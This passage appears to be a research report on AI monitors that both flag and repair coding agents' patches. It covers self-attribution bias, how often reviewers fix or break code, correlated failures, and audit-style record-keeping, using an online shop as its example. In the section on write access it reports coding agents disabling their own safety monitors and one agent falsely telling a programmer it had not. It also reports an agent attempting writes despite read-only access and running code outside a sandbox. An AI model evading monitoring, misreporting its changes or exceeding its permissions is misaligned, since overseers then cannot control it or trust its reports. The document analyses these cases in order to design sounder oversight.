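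GPT-5 was an excellent judge of its own patches in a fresh context. Letting the monitor judge a patch in the same conversation where it wrote the patch therefore seems more dangerous for the shop than using the same model for both jobs.

### Missing errors in one's own text

A model may also fail to notice its own mistakes. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error in either the user's turn or the model's own turn and let the model continue. In the simplest example, the question was what 1 + 1 makes and the inserted answer was 3. The model corrected the answer when it appeared in the user's turn, but ended its response without correcting it when it appeared in the model's own turn.

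Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as:

1 − (share put right in the model's own text ÷ share put right in the user's text)

If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's text but only 28 of the same 100 in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. The errors ranged from trivial arithmetic errors to mistakes that other models had made in long calculations.

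Tsui inserted the errors and still found a large effect, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that off-policy tests often miss self-attribution bias. The two findings may be compatible because Khullar and colleagues asked their models for a rating, while Tsui measured whether a model would interrupt itself without being asked. The position of the error could also contribute to Tsui's result, since a model normally replies to a user's wrong answer but can easily stop after a complete sentence in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of where the error falls in the conversation.

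The blind spot seems to come largely from training data. People who write example answers for models usually write polished ones, so the data rarely includes answers in which a mistake is made and then corrected. Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Without any training, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

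That last result doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning did not eliminate self-attribution bias, because a model can catch its mistakes while working and still rate the finished work too generously.

Tsui also tested models on errors they had made naturally and left uncorrected. When these errors were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, in which case hiding who wrote the text can't help. GPT-5 did far better on its own patches, but it is a stronger model and had instructions to look for faults.

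### Revising the same work again and again

In self-refinement, a model repeatedly criticizes and revises its own output. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others as evidence that self-preference grows during this process, and they suggest that marking each draft as the model's own may distort its evaluations. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the developers of ReVISE, a system that learned to check its own output, found conditions in which further refinement made the output worse.

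Even a constant bias does more damage in a loop that ends as soon as the checker approves a repair. Marino and Lane's proposal for automated compliance has such a loop, although it assigns checking and repairing to separate programs. Suppose one monitor does both jobs, and 60 of every 100 repairs it attempts are sound. If it approves all the sound repairs and 10% of the 40 bad ones, it approves 64 repairs, 4 of them bad. It retries the other 36 with the same odds until it has approved them all, so about 6% of the delivered repairs are faulty.

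Now suppose the monitor is more lenient because the repairs are its own, and it approves 40% of the bad ones. It approves 76 repairs in every 100 attempts, and 16 of those are bad, so about 21% of the delivered repairs are faulty. It also finishes sooner, after an average of 1.3 attempts instead of 1.6, so a developer who judged it by speed would think it had improved.

### When a monitor edits another model's patch

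In the shop, the coding agent writes the patch and the monitor rewrites the database command. If the monitor is then asked in the same conversation whether the patch is ready, it is judging text that it wrote in its previous turn. GPT-5's AUROC fell to 0.92 in this arrangement, so a monitor that repairs shouldn't give the final approval in the conversation where it made the repair. Most of that loss disappears if the check is done in a fresh context, which is easy to arrange.

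But each patch in Khullar and colleagues' experiments had a single author. In the shop, the monitor might change two lines of a 40-line patch. It could then be lenient about only those two lines, or about the whole patch because it helped write it. Leniency about the whole patch would be worse, because the monitor would also be less strict when it rechecked the agent's 38 lines for faults it had missed.

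The format of the edit might affect which of these happens. If the monitor rewrites the whole patch, all 40 lines appear in its own turn, whereas if it writes only the two replacement lines, the other 38 stay in the user's turn. A developer could test this by having a monitor edit patches with two known faults, one of them in lines it has no reason to touch, and then comparing how it rates the result after a full rewrite, after a two-line edit, and in a fresh context.

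The bias could also affect a monitor's decision to edit. Eight of the ten judges in Chae and colleagues' study marked work down when it was labeled as another model's. A monitor with the same bias might rewrite sound commands from the agent and then rate its own versions as improvements. The monitor's ratings wouldn't reveal this, but running the same tests on both versions of the patch might.

These experiments all measure ratings, choices or corrections, not whether a model that can repair a fault still reports it. Self-attribution bias gives a monitor no obvious reason to hide the agent's original mistake, because the monitor didn't make it. But the bias could make the monitor less likely to report a fault in its own earlier repair, at least while that repair is in the same conversation. The tests also didn't reward or penalize the models for their ratings, so the results don't show how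 the bias would combine with a reward for not reporting faults.

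## How well AI systems correct outputs, and what their records show

Self-attribution bias makes it risky to let a monitor approve its own repairs, but the size of the risk depends on how often the repairs are wrong. Several researchers published measurements of this in 2026, nearly all of them for code, because tests can show whether a program worked before an edit and whether it works afterward.

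### Reviewers that rewrite without comment

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to silent repair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems, and one of the two models then reviewed each draft. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to return either the original program or a corrected version, without explanation. Hidden tests showed whether the draft and the final version worked.

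| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Working programs before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 72%, then 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 72%, then 84% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91%, then 91% |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91%, then 83% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 30% of Opus 4.7's faulty drafts but broke 12% of the working ones. By the residual-rate formula, a reviewer with those rates fixes more drafts than it breaks only if more than about 29% of the drafts are faulty, and only 9% of Opus 4.7's were.

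Xiang and colleagues read some of the cases. GPT-5.5 seemed to throw away the writer's approach when it was unsure, and in one case it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. Opus 4.7 more often kept the draft and fixed one part of it. This is an impression, because the researchers didn't count the rewrites. GPT-5.5 was also the weaker of the two at these problems, and the researchers never prompted the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needed changing, which may have made the results worse. The sample is small, and the drop from 91% to 83% is barely statistically significant.

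The experiment measures repair but not detection. When a draft was still faulty after review, the reviewer may have missed the fault or spotted it and failed to fix it. The researchers could count fixes and breakages only because they saved the drafts. If the online shop used the same prompt and kept only the final programs, it would see that 83% of them worked, but not that 91% had worked before the review. It would also have no record of why the reviewer made each edit, because the prompt told the reviewer not to give reasons.

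### Reviewers that give a verdict and propose a fix

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) measured detection and repair separately. Six models from six companies, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, read 1,036 short Python and Java programs, of which 612 had bugs. One prompt asked only whether the program met its written requirement. Another also asked the model to explain any rejection, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected version. The third setup is the closest of these systems to an auditor who proposes an adjusting entry, because a developer would get the verdict, reason and proposed fix while still having the original program.

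The models found about 99% of the buggy programs with every prompt. They accepted 1.0% of them when asked only for a verdict and 0.8% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. When a model correctly rejected a program and was asked to fix it, the fix passed the tests 93% of the time, and 85% of the time on the two strictest sets of tests.

Asking the models for explanations and fixes led to more false alarms. They rejected 10.6% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they had to explain it, and 16.0% when they also had to supply a fix. When they "fixed" a program that was already correct, the new version failed or wouldn't run 17.5% of the time. Applying every fix automatically would therefore break about 2.8% of correct programs (16.0% × 17.5%).

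Some of these apparent false alarms identified real defects. Farrag checked disputed programs against their written requirements and found that 79 programs labeled correct failed on valid inputs. With corrected labels, the false-alarm rate was 3.7% when models gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. Applying the fixes automatically would break about 1.7% of sound programs. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected.

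Farrag repeated a study by Jin and Chen (2026), *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, which used older models and found many more false alarms. By Farrag's calculation, those models rejected an average of 42% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 61% when they also had to give an explanation and a fix. In nearly half of the rejections counted as mistaken, the stated reason was an error in the program's logic, and in another 14% it was a requirement missing from the task. Some of those rejections were probably right too, since both studies used many of the same programs.

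### Whether permission to edit changes what a monitor reports

No published experiment appears to have given copies of one monitor the same patches, allowed only some of the copies to edit, and compared what they reported. Farrag's study comes closest. In it, a model had to write a fix only if it rejected a program. Asking for a fix as well as an explanation raised the false-alarm rate by another 1.9 percentage points, whereas models should have rejected fewer programs if the extra work made them reluctant to find fault.

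This is mildly reassuring about one worry, that a monitor allowed to make repairs would flag less. But the models had to give a verdict before they offered a fix, so they couldn't repair a fault silently. They also weren't rewarded for staying quiet, and they hadn't written the programs themselves. The rise in false alarms may shrink as models improve. Asking for a fix as well as a verdict raised false alarms by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but only 1.9 for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5.

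Xiang and colleagues' reviewers, by contrast, could make repairs but had no way to report faults. A direct test of whether being able to edit affects reporting would have to let every copy of the monitor report faults and let only half of them edit as well. The developer could then repeat the test with a reward for each working patch, to see whether the reward widens any difference in reporting between the two groups.

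### Finding faults in larger jobs

Models find far fewer faults when they are working on a larger job and nobody has asked them to look. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to software in stages, agents failed to notice an earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed the error in the other 50 stages and repaired it in 34, or about 3.5% of all the stages that followed a failure.

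The agents' own tests were weak predictors of results on the benchmark's hidden tests, where the average pass rate was 52.9% when an agent's own final tests passed and 47.9% when they failed.

Systems built to hunt for faults do much better. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, an American defense research agency, in which AI systems had to find and patch security flaws without human help. They found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted, and Ghanem reports that the organizers accepted patches for 68% of the flaws the systems found. The systems also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task. Ghanem gives no figure for how much working code the patches broke.

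Repair was the weaker step in the contest and in Farrag's study, but the agents in *FeatureArc* were much worse at noticing errors than at fixing the ones they noticed. The shop therefore shouldn't expect its coding agent to notice old faults as it works, and has good reason to run a monitor to look for them.

Even a model assigned to review code can struggle with larger software. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that models reviewing a finished implementation did barely better than chance. The 99% detection rate for short programs probably wouldn't hold for a patch that changes many parts of the shop's website.

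### Separate programs for inspection and repair

Marino and Lane's proposal gives monitoring to one program, the Inspector, and repair to another, the Mechanic, so its success depends on what the Inspector reports to the Mechanic. If a dataset contains more errors than the EU's AI Act allows, for example, the Inspector has to name the dataset and the provision it violates, not just report "non-compliant". The Mechanic then chooses a tool, such as one that corrects the data or retrains the model. A third program supervises both and may pause the whole AI system if they keep repeating the process without fixing the problem.

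*Built on Broken Assumptions* provides some evidence that the amount of detail in feedback matters. Coding agents told only that a check had failed repaired a third to a half of their failures in one round, but they also broke more things that had been working, raising the regression rate by 3 to 9 percentage points. Telling agents once which tests had failed achieved about as much as telling them three times that something was wrong.

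A Mechanic can also do damage by acting on a wrong diagnosis. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), researchers falsely told coding agents running on 14 recent models that their finished, correct work had caused a later failure. The agents damaged that work in up to 60% of runs. They had no way to check the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Marino and Lane recognize that a mistaken Inspector could trigger unnecessary repairs, but they consider missed violations worse. Their Mechanic would be safer if it could refuse a repair and ask for evidence.

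Marino and Lane also propose a benchmark made of complete snapshots of AI systems, including their data, code and documentation. Some of these systems would break the law, and human experts would write the correct diagnosis for each one that did. To test a Mechanic, researchers would use an Inspector already known to be reliable, because an unreliable one might approve bad repairs.

One proposed measure of a good Mechanic is how rarely the Inspector rejects its repairs. That is reasonable when the Inspector is reliable, but using the same measure to train the two programs together could make the Inspector lenient. Training a model against its monitor can make the monitor less informative. Similarly, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that training on a tired person's approvals rewards work that is easy to approve without close checking.

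An auditor or regulator who ran the Inspector would know about every violation it diagnosed. But Marino and Lane's design goals don't require either program to record repairs, and the Inspector returns nothing once it finds the system compliant. A developer who ran both programs could therefore fix a violation without leaving a record of it.

### Measuring whether two models fail together

Putting the Inspector and Mechanic in different companies doesn't ensure that they make different mistakes. Ghanem cites an engineering standard, IEEE 1012, under which a checker is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet that standard and still license the same AI model, or use models trained on the same public code. Ghanem argues that people should measure independence for each pair of models that build, defend or test software,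 instead of inferring it from who owns them.

Suppose half of the shop's patches are easy to write and half are hard. The coding agent puts a flaw in 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, or 5% overall. The monitor misses 5% of the flaws in easy patches and 35% of those in hard patches, an average of 20%. If the two failed independently, 5% × 20% = 1% of patches would go live with a flaw. The true figure is higher, because the monitor is weakest on the patches where the agent makes the most mistakes:

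(1% × 5% + 9% × 35%) ÷ 2 = 1.6%

The extra 0.6 percentage points is the covariance between the agent's flaw rate and the monitor's miss rate. Ghanem divides the actual rate by the rate expected if the agent and monitor failed independently, which gives a "coincident-failure ratio" of 1.6 here. A ratio above 1 means that the two tend to fail on the same patches. The shop can estimate the ratio by dividing the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own flaws (32% in this example) by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted evenly across easy and hard patches (20%).

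However, the agent and the monitor in the example need not have anything in common. Both do worse on hard patches, as almost any two models would. The shop can conclude from a ratio of 1.6 that planted faults make its monitor look better than it is, but not that another vendor's monitor would do better. To find that out, the shop would have to run the other vendor's monitor on the same two sets of flaws. If its ratio was also about 1.6, the likely cause would be the hard patches and not shared training.

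Ghanem cites three studies suggesting that models make similar mistakes. Ron and others had coding agents write 48 versions of one program, using 23 models, and many versions failed in the same places. A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and others compared 12 models on 224 problems and found that combining five of them gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their mistakes had been independent. Goel and others found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

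The first two studies compare programs that different models wrote, which isn't quite comparing a writer with its checker. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether models that build, defend and test software all fail together. Shared training also doesn't make a reviewer useless, since GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 faulty drafts in Xiang and colleagues' study. Opus 4.7 fixed 26, but it was the stronger programmer, so the difference may have nothing to do with independence. The pairing that did harm combined models from different companies.

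For some faults, the shop could use a checker that isn't a language model, such as a scanner with a fixed rule against pasting customers' text into database commands. The scanner doesn't depend on a model's judgment of what normal code looks like. Ghanem prefers such tools where they exist, but notes that they catch only the types of fault they were written for and can't detect errors in the requirement itself.

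### What the records contain

In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), a developer used an agent to restructure 189 files in a program of 717,000 lines. The developer kept the agent from automatically correcting its own code when it failed to compile or failed its tests, so that these failures would stay visible. The remaining failures were fixed in a separate session of less than an hour.

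The agent made 116 corrections in 17 rounds to code that departed from the planned design, and it logged each round. The logs of the first six rounds run to 482 pages for 61 corrections, so the information is there, but few people would read it all. Those six rounds had 10, 12, 9, 21, 2 and 7 corrections, in that order. The counts alone can't show whether the agent was running out of faults to correct or had started to miss them.

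A record can also show a check as successful when it was incomplete or ended in an error. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which an agent from one company reviews the work of an agent from another. The reviewer can only advise, and the system keeps evidence of every attempt. In a pilot, the reviewer found something important in 8 of 20 pieces of work. But Xu and Chen discovered that the system had counted some reviews as successful when the reviewer had received only part of the work. It had also accepted a verdict from a reviewer that had exited with an error.

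Farrag found a similar problem in the code that Jin and Chen released. For one benchmark, the code defined the tests but never ran them, so it passed every program that loaded, including 252 with bugs.

Even a test that ran may have checked the wrong version of the program. Farrag also had OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 programs with permission to run code. It ran commands in 171 of the reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own rewrite and ran only the rewrite. The agent accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones. The log of such a review would contain a test of the repair but no evidence that the original was faulty.

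Running the original as well would give better evidence, though it might not prevent many false alarms. When Farrag showed the six other models what each program did on the examples in its requirement, their false-alarm rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

Some records preserve disagreement. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends a separate reviewer that can read a draft but not change it. The reviewer must rank problems by severity and give a pass or fail verdict. After someone corrects the draft, the reviewer checks it again, and the original objections stay in the record.

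### Write access and the October 2026 incidents

A monitor that only reports problems needs permission to read the shop's code, but one that also repairs them needs permission to change it. That permission may extend to the alerts and logs that people use to supervise the monitor.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own coding agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off the security alerts on October 3 while fixing a testing system under instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring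 turned off.

Zorz (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that these were routine coding tasks. The first agent seems to have treated an instruction about chat messages as permission to disable a safeguard. OpenAI said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation and couldn't tell whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

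These incidents show that an agent with write access can weaken a safeguard during ordinary work, and that its own account of what it changed can be false. The agents were not monitors, so the incidents don't show that the power to repair corrupts a monitor. But a monitor with the same access could do similar damage if, for example, an engineer asked it to send fewer notifications and it stopped logging its repairs. Ghanem would let only people decide to disable a control.

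Telling a reviewer not to edit may not be enough. Xu and Chen ran five trials in which Codex was supposed to have read-only access, and it tried to write to files in all five, though every attempt failed. Xu and Chen gave Claude no tools for writing to files.

Technical limits can also fail if someone sets them up badly. According to the Claude Code handbook, several settings of the main session override the reviewer's own permissions, and one of them is the usual default. In Farrag's test of Codex, a sandbox (a closed environment for running code safely) sometimes blocked the agent from running Python, and Codex's automatic approval setting then let the agent run the code outside the sandbox.

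A monitor can suggest a repair without write access. Farrag's six models returned their fixes as text. The shop could have a simple program save the original patch, apply the fix to that patch alone and run the tests. The monitor would then have no access to the alerts, the log or its own settings.

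## Rules that allow repair but keep the record

A team can apply a monitor's fix and still keep the evidence of the fault if it saves each original patch first. Audit regulators similarly let auditors propose corrections but require them to keep a list of the errors. American auditors must also show much of that list to people other than the managers who made the errors.

### What auditors must record and report

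A company's audit committee consists of the directors who oversee its accounts and its auditor. The PCAOB's *AS 1301* (2012) requires the auditor to give this committee a list of the errors management left uncorrected and to discuss why they are immaterial. The auditor must also tell the committee about any corrected errors, apart from clearly trivial ones, that the company might not have found without the audit, and discuss what they imply about how the company prepares its accounts. An auditor who gets a $2 million sale moved to the right year therefore can't leave the error unreported just because the published figure is correct.

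The condition about what the company would have found by itself is worth copying. Some unsafe patches would fail the online shop's automatic tests even if the monitor never read them. The shop should separately count the faults that only the monitor catches, because those would reach customers when the monitor is down.

British rules are weaker on this point. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), issued by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), requires auditors to record every error that isn't clearly trivial and whether management corrected it. It requires them to tell the board about uncorrected errors, but not about corrected ones. It notes only that hearing about material corrections may help the board review the company's controls. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 260* (2025) adds a general duty to report other significant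 matters, which would probably cover a large correction, though the auditor decides what is significant.

American auditors don't always follow their stricter rule. According to the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2024), failing to give the committee the list of corrected errors is one of the most common deficiencies inspectors find in audits of smaller listed companies. Auditors also commonly omit routine paperwork, such as copies of letters, so forgetfulness is at least as likely an explanation as concealment. Some firms now make their auditors fill in standard forms, which the PCAOB's staff consider good practice. The shop can avoid the problem by having a program send the record automatically.

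An auditor must also tell the committee about significant disagreements with management, even settled ones, and about significant delays in getting information. Some managers in China may have disputed errors or withheld records to avoid a damaging report. Managers gain less from these tactics if the auditor must report them too. The shop could similarly log each time an engineer overrules the monitor or asks it to flag less.

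These duties mostly address the worry about hidden failures. They don't make auditors better judges of their own suggestions, and an auditor who wants to hide an error can still leave it off the list.

### Who approves the work and who checks the checker

PCAOB rules also require the audit committee to approve certain tax services, and services related to a company's internal controls, before the auditor provides them. This takes the decision away from the managers whose accounts the auditor is checking. It does little to prevent self-review, because the auditor may still have to judge the results of its own approved work.

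The shop could approve kinds of repair in advance instead of approving each one. It might let the monitor change how a database command receives a customer's text, but not change the code that checks passwords. Drawing up the list takes an engineer a few hours and doesn't delay any patches. The list won't restrain the monitor much if it contains a category as broad as "security fixes", or if the monitor decides which category its own edit belongs to. A simple program can at least check which files an edit changes.

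Britain's separation of audit from consulting within the four largest audit firms addresses pressure on auditors from the rest of their firm. Quick and colleagues report that Britain had already restricted what these firms may sell to the listed companies, banks and insurers they audit, so the separation was presumably aimed more at consulting's general influence on auditors. It can reduce that influence only if auditors' pay and promotion stop depending on consulting sales. An AI vendor could likewise give its monitor and its repair model separate teams and budgets, but that would cost more, and the same executives would still set both budgets.

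The United States came close to requiring an outside check on audit firms. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted QC 1000, a standard for audit firms' quality control. Firms that audit more than 100 companies would have needed at least one independent person to evaluate the judgments behind the firm's conclusions about its own quality control. The PCAOB's *Inviting Broader Stakeholder Perspectives on Proposed Amendments to QC 1000* traces the idea of including independent people in firms' governance back to at least 2008, and describes outside perspectives as a way to reduce commercial pressure.

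The PCAOB (2026) dropped the requirement on September 9, before it had taken effect. The SEC approved the amended standard, QC 1000, on November 2 (Bramwell, 2026), and it takes effect on December 15.

One argument, Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, was that some firms had trouble finding qualified people. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, also pointed out that the firm would choose and pay the evaluator and could dismiss them, so the evaluator might prefer to protect the relationship.

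The PCAOB's investor advisers wanted to keep some form of independent challenge. One of them, Jeffrey Mahoney, argued that the board had overlooked the growing role of private equity in accounting firms. He also thought it had overstated the cost by basing it on the pay of S&P 500 directors, whose job is much broader. George Botic, a board member, voted for the amendments as a whole but regretted this one. He doubted that the five firms that audit more than 500 companies would find the requirement hard to meet, or that anyone could measure its costs and benefits well enough to settle the question.

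Logothetis's objection is good, but it is as much a reason to have someone else appoint the evaluator as to have no evaluator. He acknowledged that independent appointment would strengthen the role, but thought it would be hard to arrange for private firms. It is less difficult for the shop because, as the customer, it can choose and pay for a second, outside monitor that the first monitor's vendor can't dismiss. The problem returns if the shop leaves the choice to the team whose results depend on the first monitor looking good.

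### Procedures for an AI monitor

The cheapest procedure is to save the original patch and a description of the fault before anyone edits the code. Storing 10,000 short patches costs almost nothing and delays each one by a fraction of a second. A separate program should save the code, so that the record doesn't depend on the monitor. The archive is a security risk, because some faulty patches contain passwords and a thief would learn what mistakes the agent tends to make. Engineers may also never read it. The FRC lets an auditor who finds many small uncorrected errors report their number and total effect instead of listing each one, and a monthly count of faults by type would give the shop a similar summary.

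When one model finds faults and another repairs them, the first has to describe each fault to the second, and that description serves as a report. The finder also has no repairs of its own to defend. A second model has to read each flagged patch, which usually adds a delay of seconds or minutes. Some knowledge may also be lost, since the auditors in Joe and Vandervelde's experiment learned from consulting only when they did it themselves. The arrangement fails if the finder's description is too vague, if both models miss the same faults, or if the developer rewards both whenever a patch ships. The repairer also needs permission to refuse a repair.

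After a repair, a copy of the monitor can read the whole patch in a fresh context. This resembles the second check that the PCAOB and the FRC require after management corrects an account. GPT-5's results suggest that a fresh context removes most of a model's leniency toward its own patches. The check requires one more reading per repaired patch and doesn't catch faults the model can't recognize. The record of the repair should stay out of the new context, because an explanation of why the fix works might persuade the checker.

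The shop could also deliver a random sample of low-stakes patches, such as changes to the wording of help pages, without repairing them. Comparing these with similar repaired patches would show whether the repairs make any difference to customers. This causes no delay, but some customers see the mistakes. It is also a poor way to measure the base failure rate, because 15 faults in 300 patches would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 8%, and an agent that writes good help pages may also write bad database commands. If the shop has saved the original patches, it can check those instead, or run them on a private copy of the website.

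Finally, a developer who trains these models can score each on its own task. The agent's score would depend on its original patch, the finder's on the faults that an independent check confirms, and the repairer's on whether the finished patch works. The checks cost money, but they don't delay delivery, and the developer can limit them to a sample. The finder may still learn to report whatever the checker tends to confirm, including trivial faults.

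A monitor also needs a reason to report its own bad repairs. The developer could waive the usual deduction for a bad repair when the monitor reports it, as long as the reward for reporting is too small to encourage the monitor to botch repairs on purpose.

| Procedure | Loss of independence | Hidden base failure rate | Reasons not to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save every original automatically | No effect | Reveals it, if someone checks the originals | Weakens them, because silence hides less |
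| One model finds, another repairs | Reduces it | Records the faults found, but not those missed | Weakens them, unless the two share a reward |
| Recheck in a fresh context | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Leave some low-stakes patches unrepaired | No effect | Gives a rough figure for those patches only | No effect |
| Score reports separately | No direct effect | Helps, by encouraging a fuller log | Weakens them, if checks confirm the faults |

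### A month with 10,000 patches

Suppose the agent writes 10,000 patches in a month, and a program saves each one. The first monitor reads them all and records faults in 480. The other 9,520 go live immediately.

A second model receives the 480 patches with descriptions of their faults and edits them. A checker then reads each edited patch in a fresh context, and a program runs the tests. Together they reject 50 patches, which go to the engineers. The other 430 go live.

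At the end of the month, an outside monitor chosen by the shop checks both versions of all 480 patches. It also checks the originals of a random 1,000 of the 9,520 patches that the first monitor passed. Engineers decide the unclear cases.

In the study, 400 of the 480 flagged patches were faulty and the other 80 were sound. The second model repaired 360 of the faulty patches but broke 16 of the sound ones, which left 56 bad patches. The recheck stopped 42 of these, along with 8 good ones, so 14 bad patches went live.

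Of the 1,000 patches drawn at random, 10 (1%) were faulty, so the first monitor probably missed about 95 faults in the 9,520 patches it passed. The PCAOB similarly requires auditors to estimate the total error in the accounts they tested, not just add up the errors they found. The agent therefore wrote about 400 + 95 = 495 faulty patches, a base failure rate of roughly 5%. Because the sample contained only 10 faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4.5% and 5.7%.

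If models of the same ability had repaired the patches silently, with no recheck, about 95 missed faults, 40 failed repairs and 16 newly broken patches would have gone live.

| What the shop learns | With the full procedure | With silent repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's base failure rate | About 5% | Unknown |
| Share of faults the monitor finds | About 81% | Unknown |
| Share of faulty patches repaired correctly | 90% | Unknown |
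| Sound patches broken by repair | 16 | Unknown |
| Residual failure rate | About 1.1% | About 1.5%, if the shop checks a sample |

Engineers can also use the log to see what kinds of mistake the agent makes. Suppose 120 of the 400 confirmed faults were unsafe database commands. An engineer could give the agent a safe command and tell it to use only that. If this prevents two-thirds of these faults, the agent will write about 80 fewer faulty patches next month. If the models made repairs silently, they would keep fixing the same mistake 120 times a month, and nobody would know to change the agent's instructions.

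The recheck and the outside monitor add about 2,400 readings to the original 10,000. The engineers spend about 12 hours on the 50 rejected patches, at 15 minutes each, and those patches may wait a day. Nearly all the others go live within minutes, because the outside monitor runs afterward.

The estimates depend on how many faults the outside monitor catches. If planted faults show that it catches only 80% of what the first monitor missed, the 1,000 patches probably contained 12 or 13 faults instead of 10, and the base rate would be about 5.2%. The correction is small because the log already contains most of the faults. It would be much larger if both monitors missed the same kind of fault and the planted faults didn't include that kind.

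### When to repair at once and when to stop the patch

In this example, 14 of the 430 patches that went live after repair were bad, or about 3.3%. If holding a patch for an engineer costs the shop $50 in time and delay, immediate repair is cheaper on average as long as a bad patch would do less than about $1,500 of damage:

$50 ÷ 0.033 ≈ $1,500

A mistake on a help page costs far less than the limit, so the shop should let the models repair help pages. An unsafe database command could expose every customer's records, so the shop should block the patch and save the proposed fix for an engineer to approve. The 3.3% is also an average over all kinds of repair. If 10% of repairs to database commands go wrong, the limit for those repairs falls to $500.

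Stopping a patch is safe only if the website is safe without it. Suppose attackers are already using a hole in the search page, and the agent's patch closes that hole but opens a less serious one somewhere else. Waiting until morning would leave the first hole open all night. In that case, the shop should let the monitor repair and deliver the patch at once, and have an engineer review it as soon as possible. This is easier to justify for a change the shop can undo, such as a page edit that can be reversed in a minute, than for one it can't, such as sending 5,000 refunds.

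Some faults call for an investigation even when the repair would be easy. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor who thinks a potentially material error may be deliberate must look for more evidence of fraud. If senior managers were involved, even a small error may point to a wider problem. A patch that deletes a failing test or switches off a security alert deserves similar treatment. A monitor could restore the alert in one line, but the agent would still have whatever instruction or habit led it to switch the alert off. The organization should hold the patch and keep the agent's full working record until someone knows why the agent made the change.

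The shop may also need to hold patches that look sound. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider changing their plans when the errors they have found approach the level that would matter to investors, since they have probably missed others. If the agent's base failure rate rose from 5% to 10% and the monitor still caught 81% of faults, the number it missed would rise from about 95 a month to about 190. Repairing every fault in the log wouldn't fix the missed ones. The shop could decide in advance that if the monitor flags more than, say, 8% of a day's patches, every patch that touches customers' records waits for an engineer, even if the monitor has passed it.
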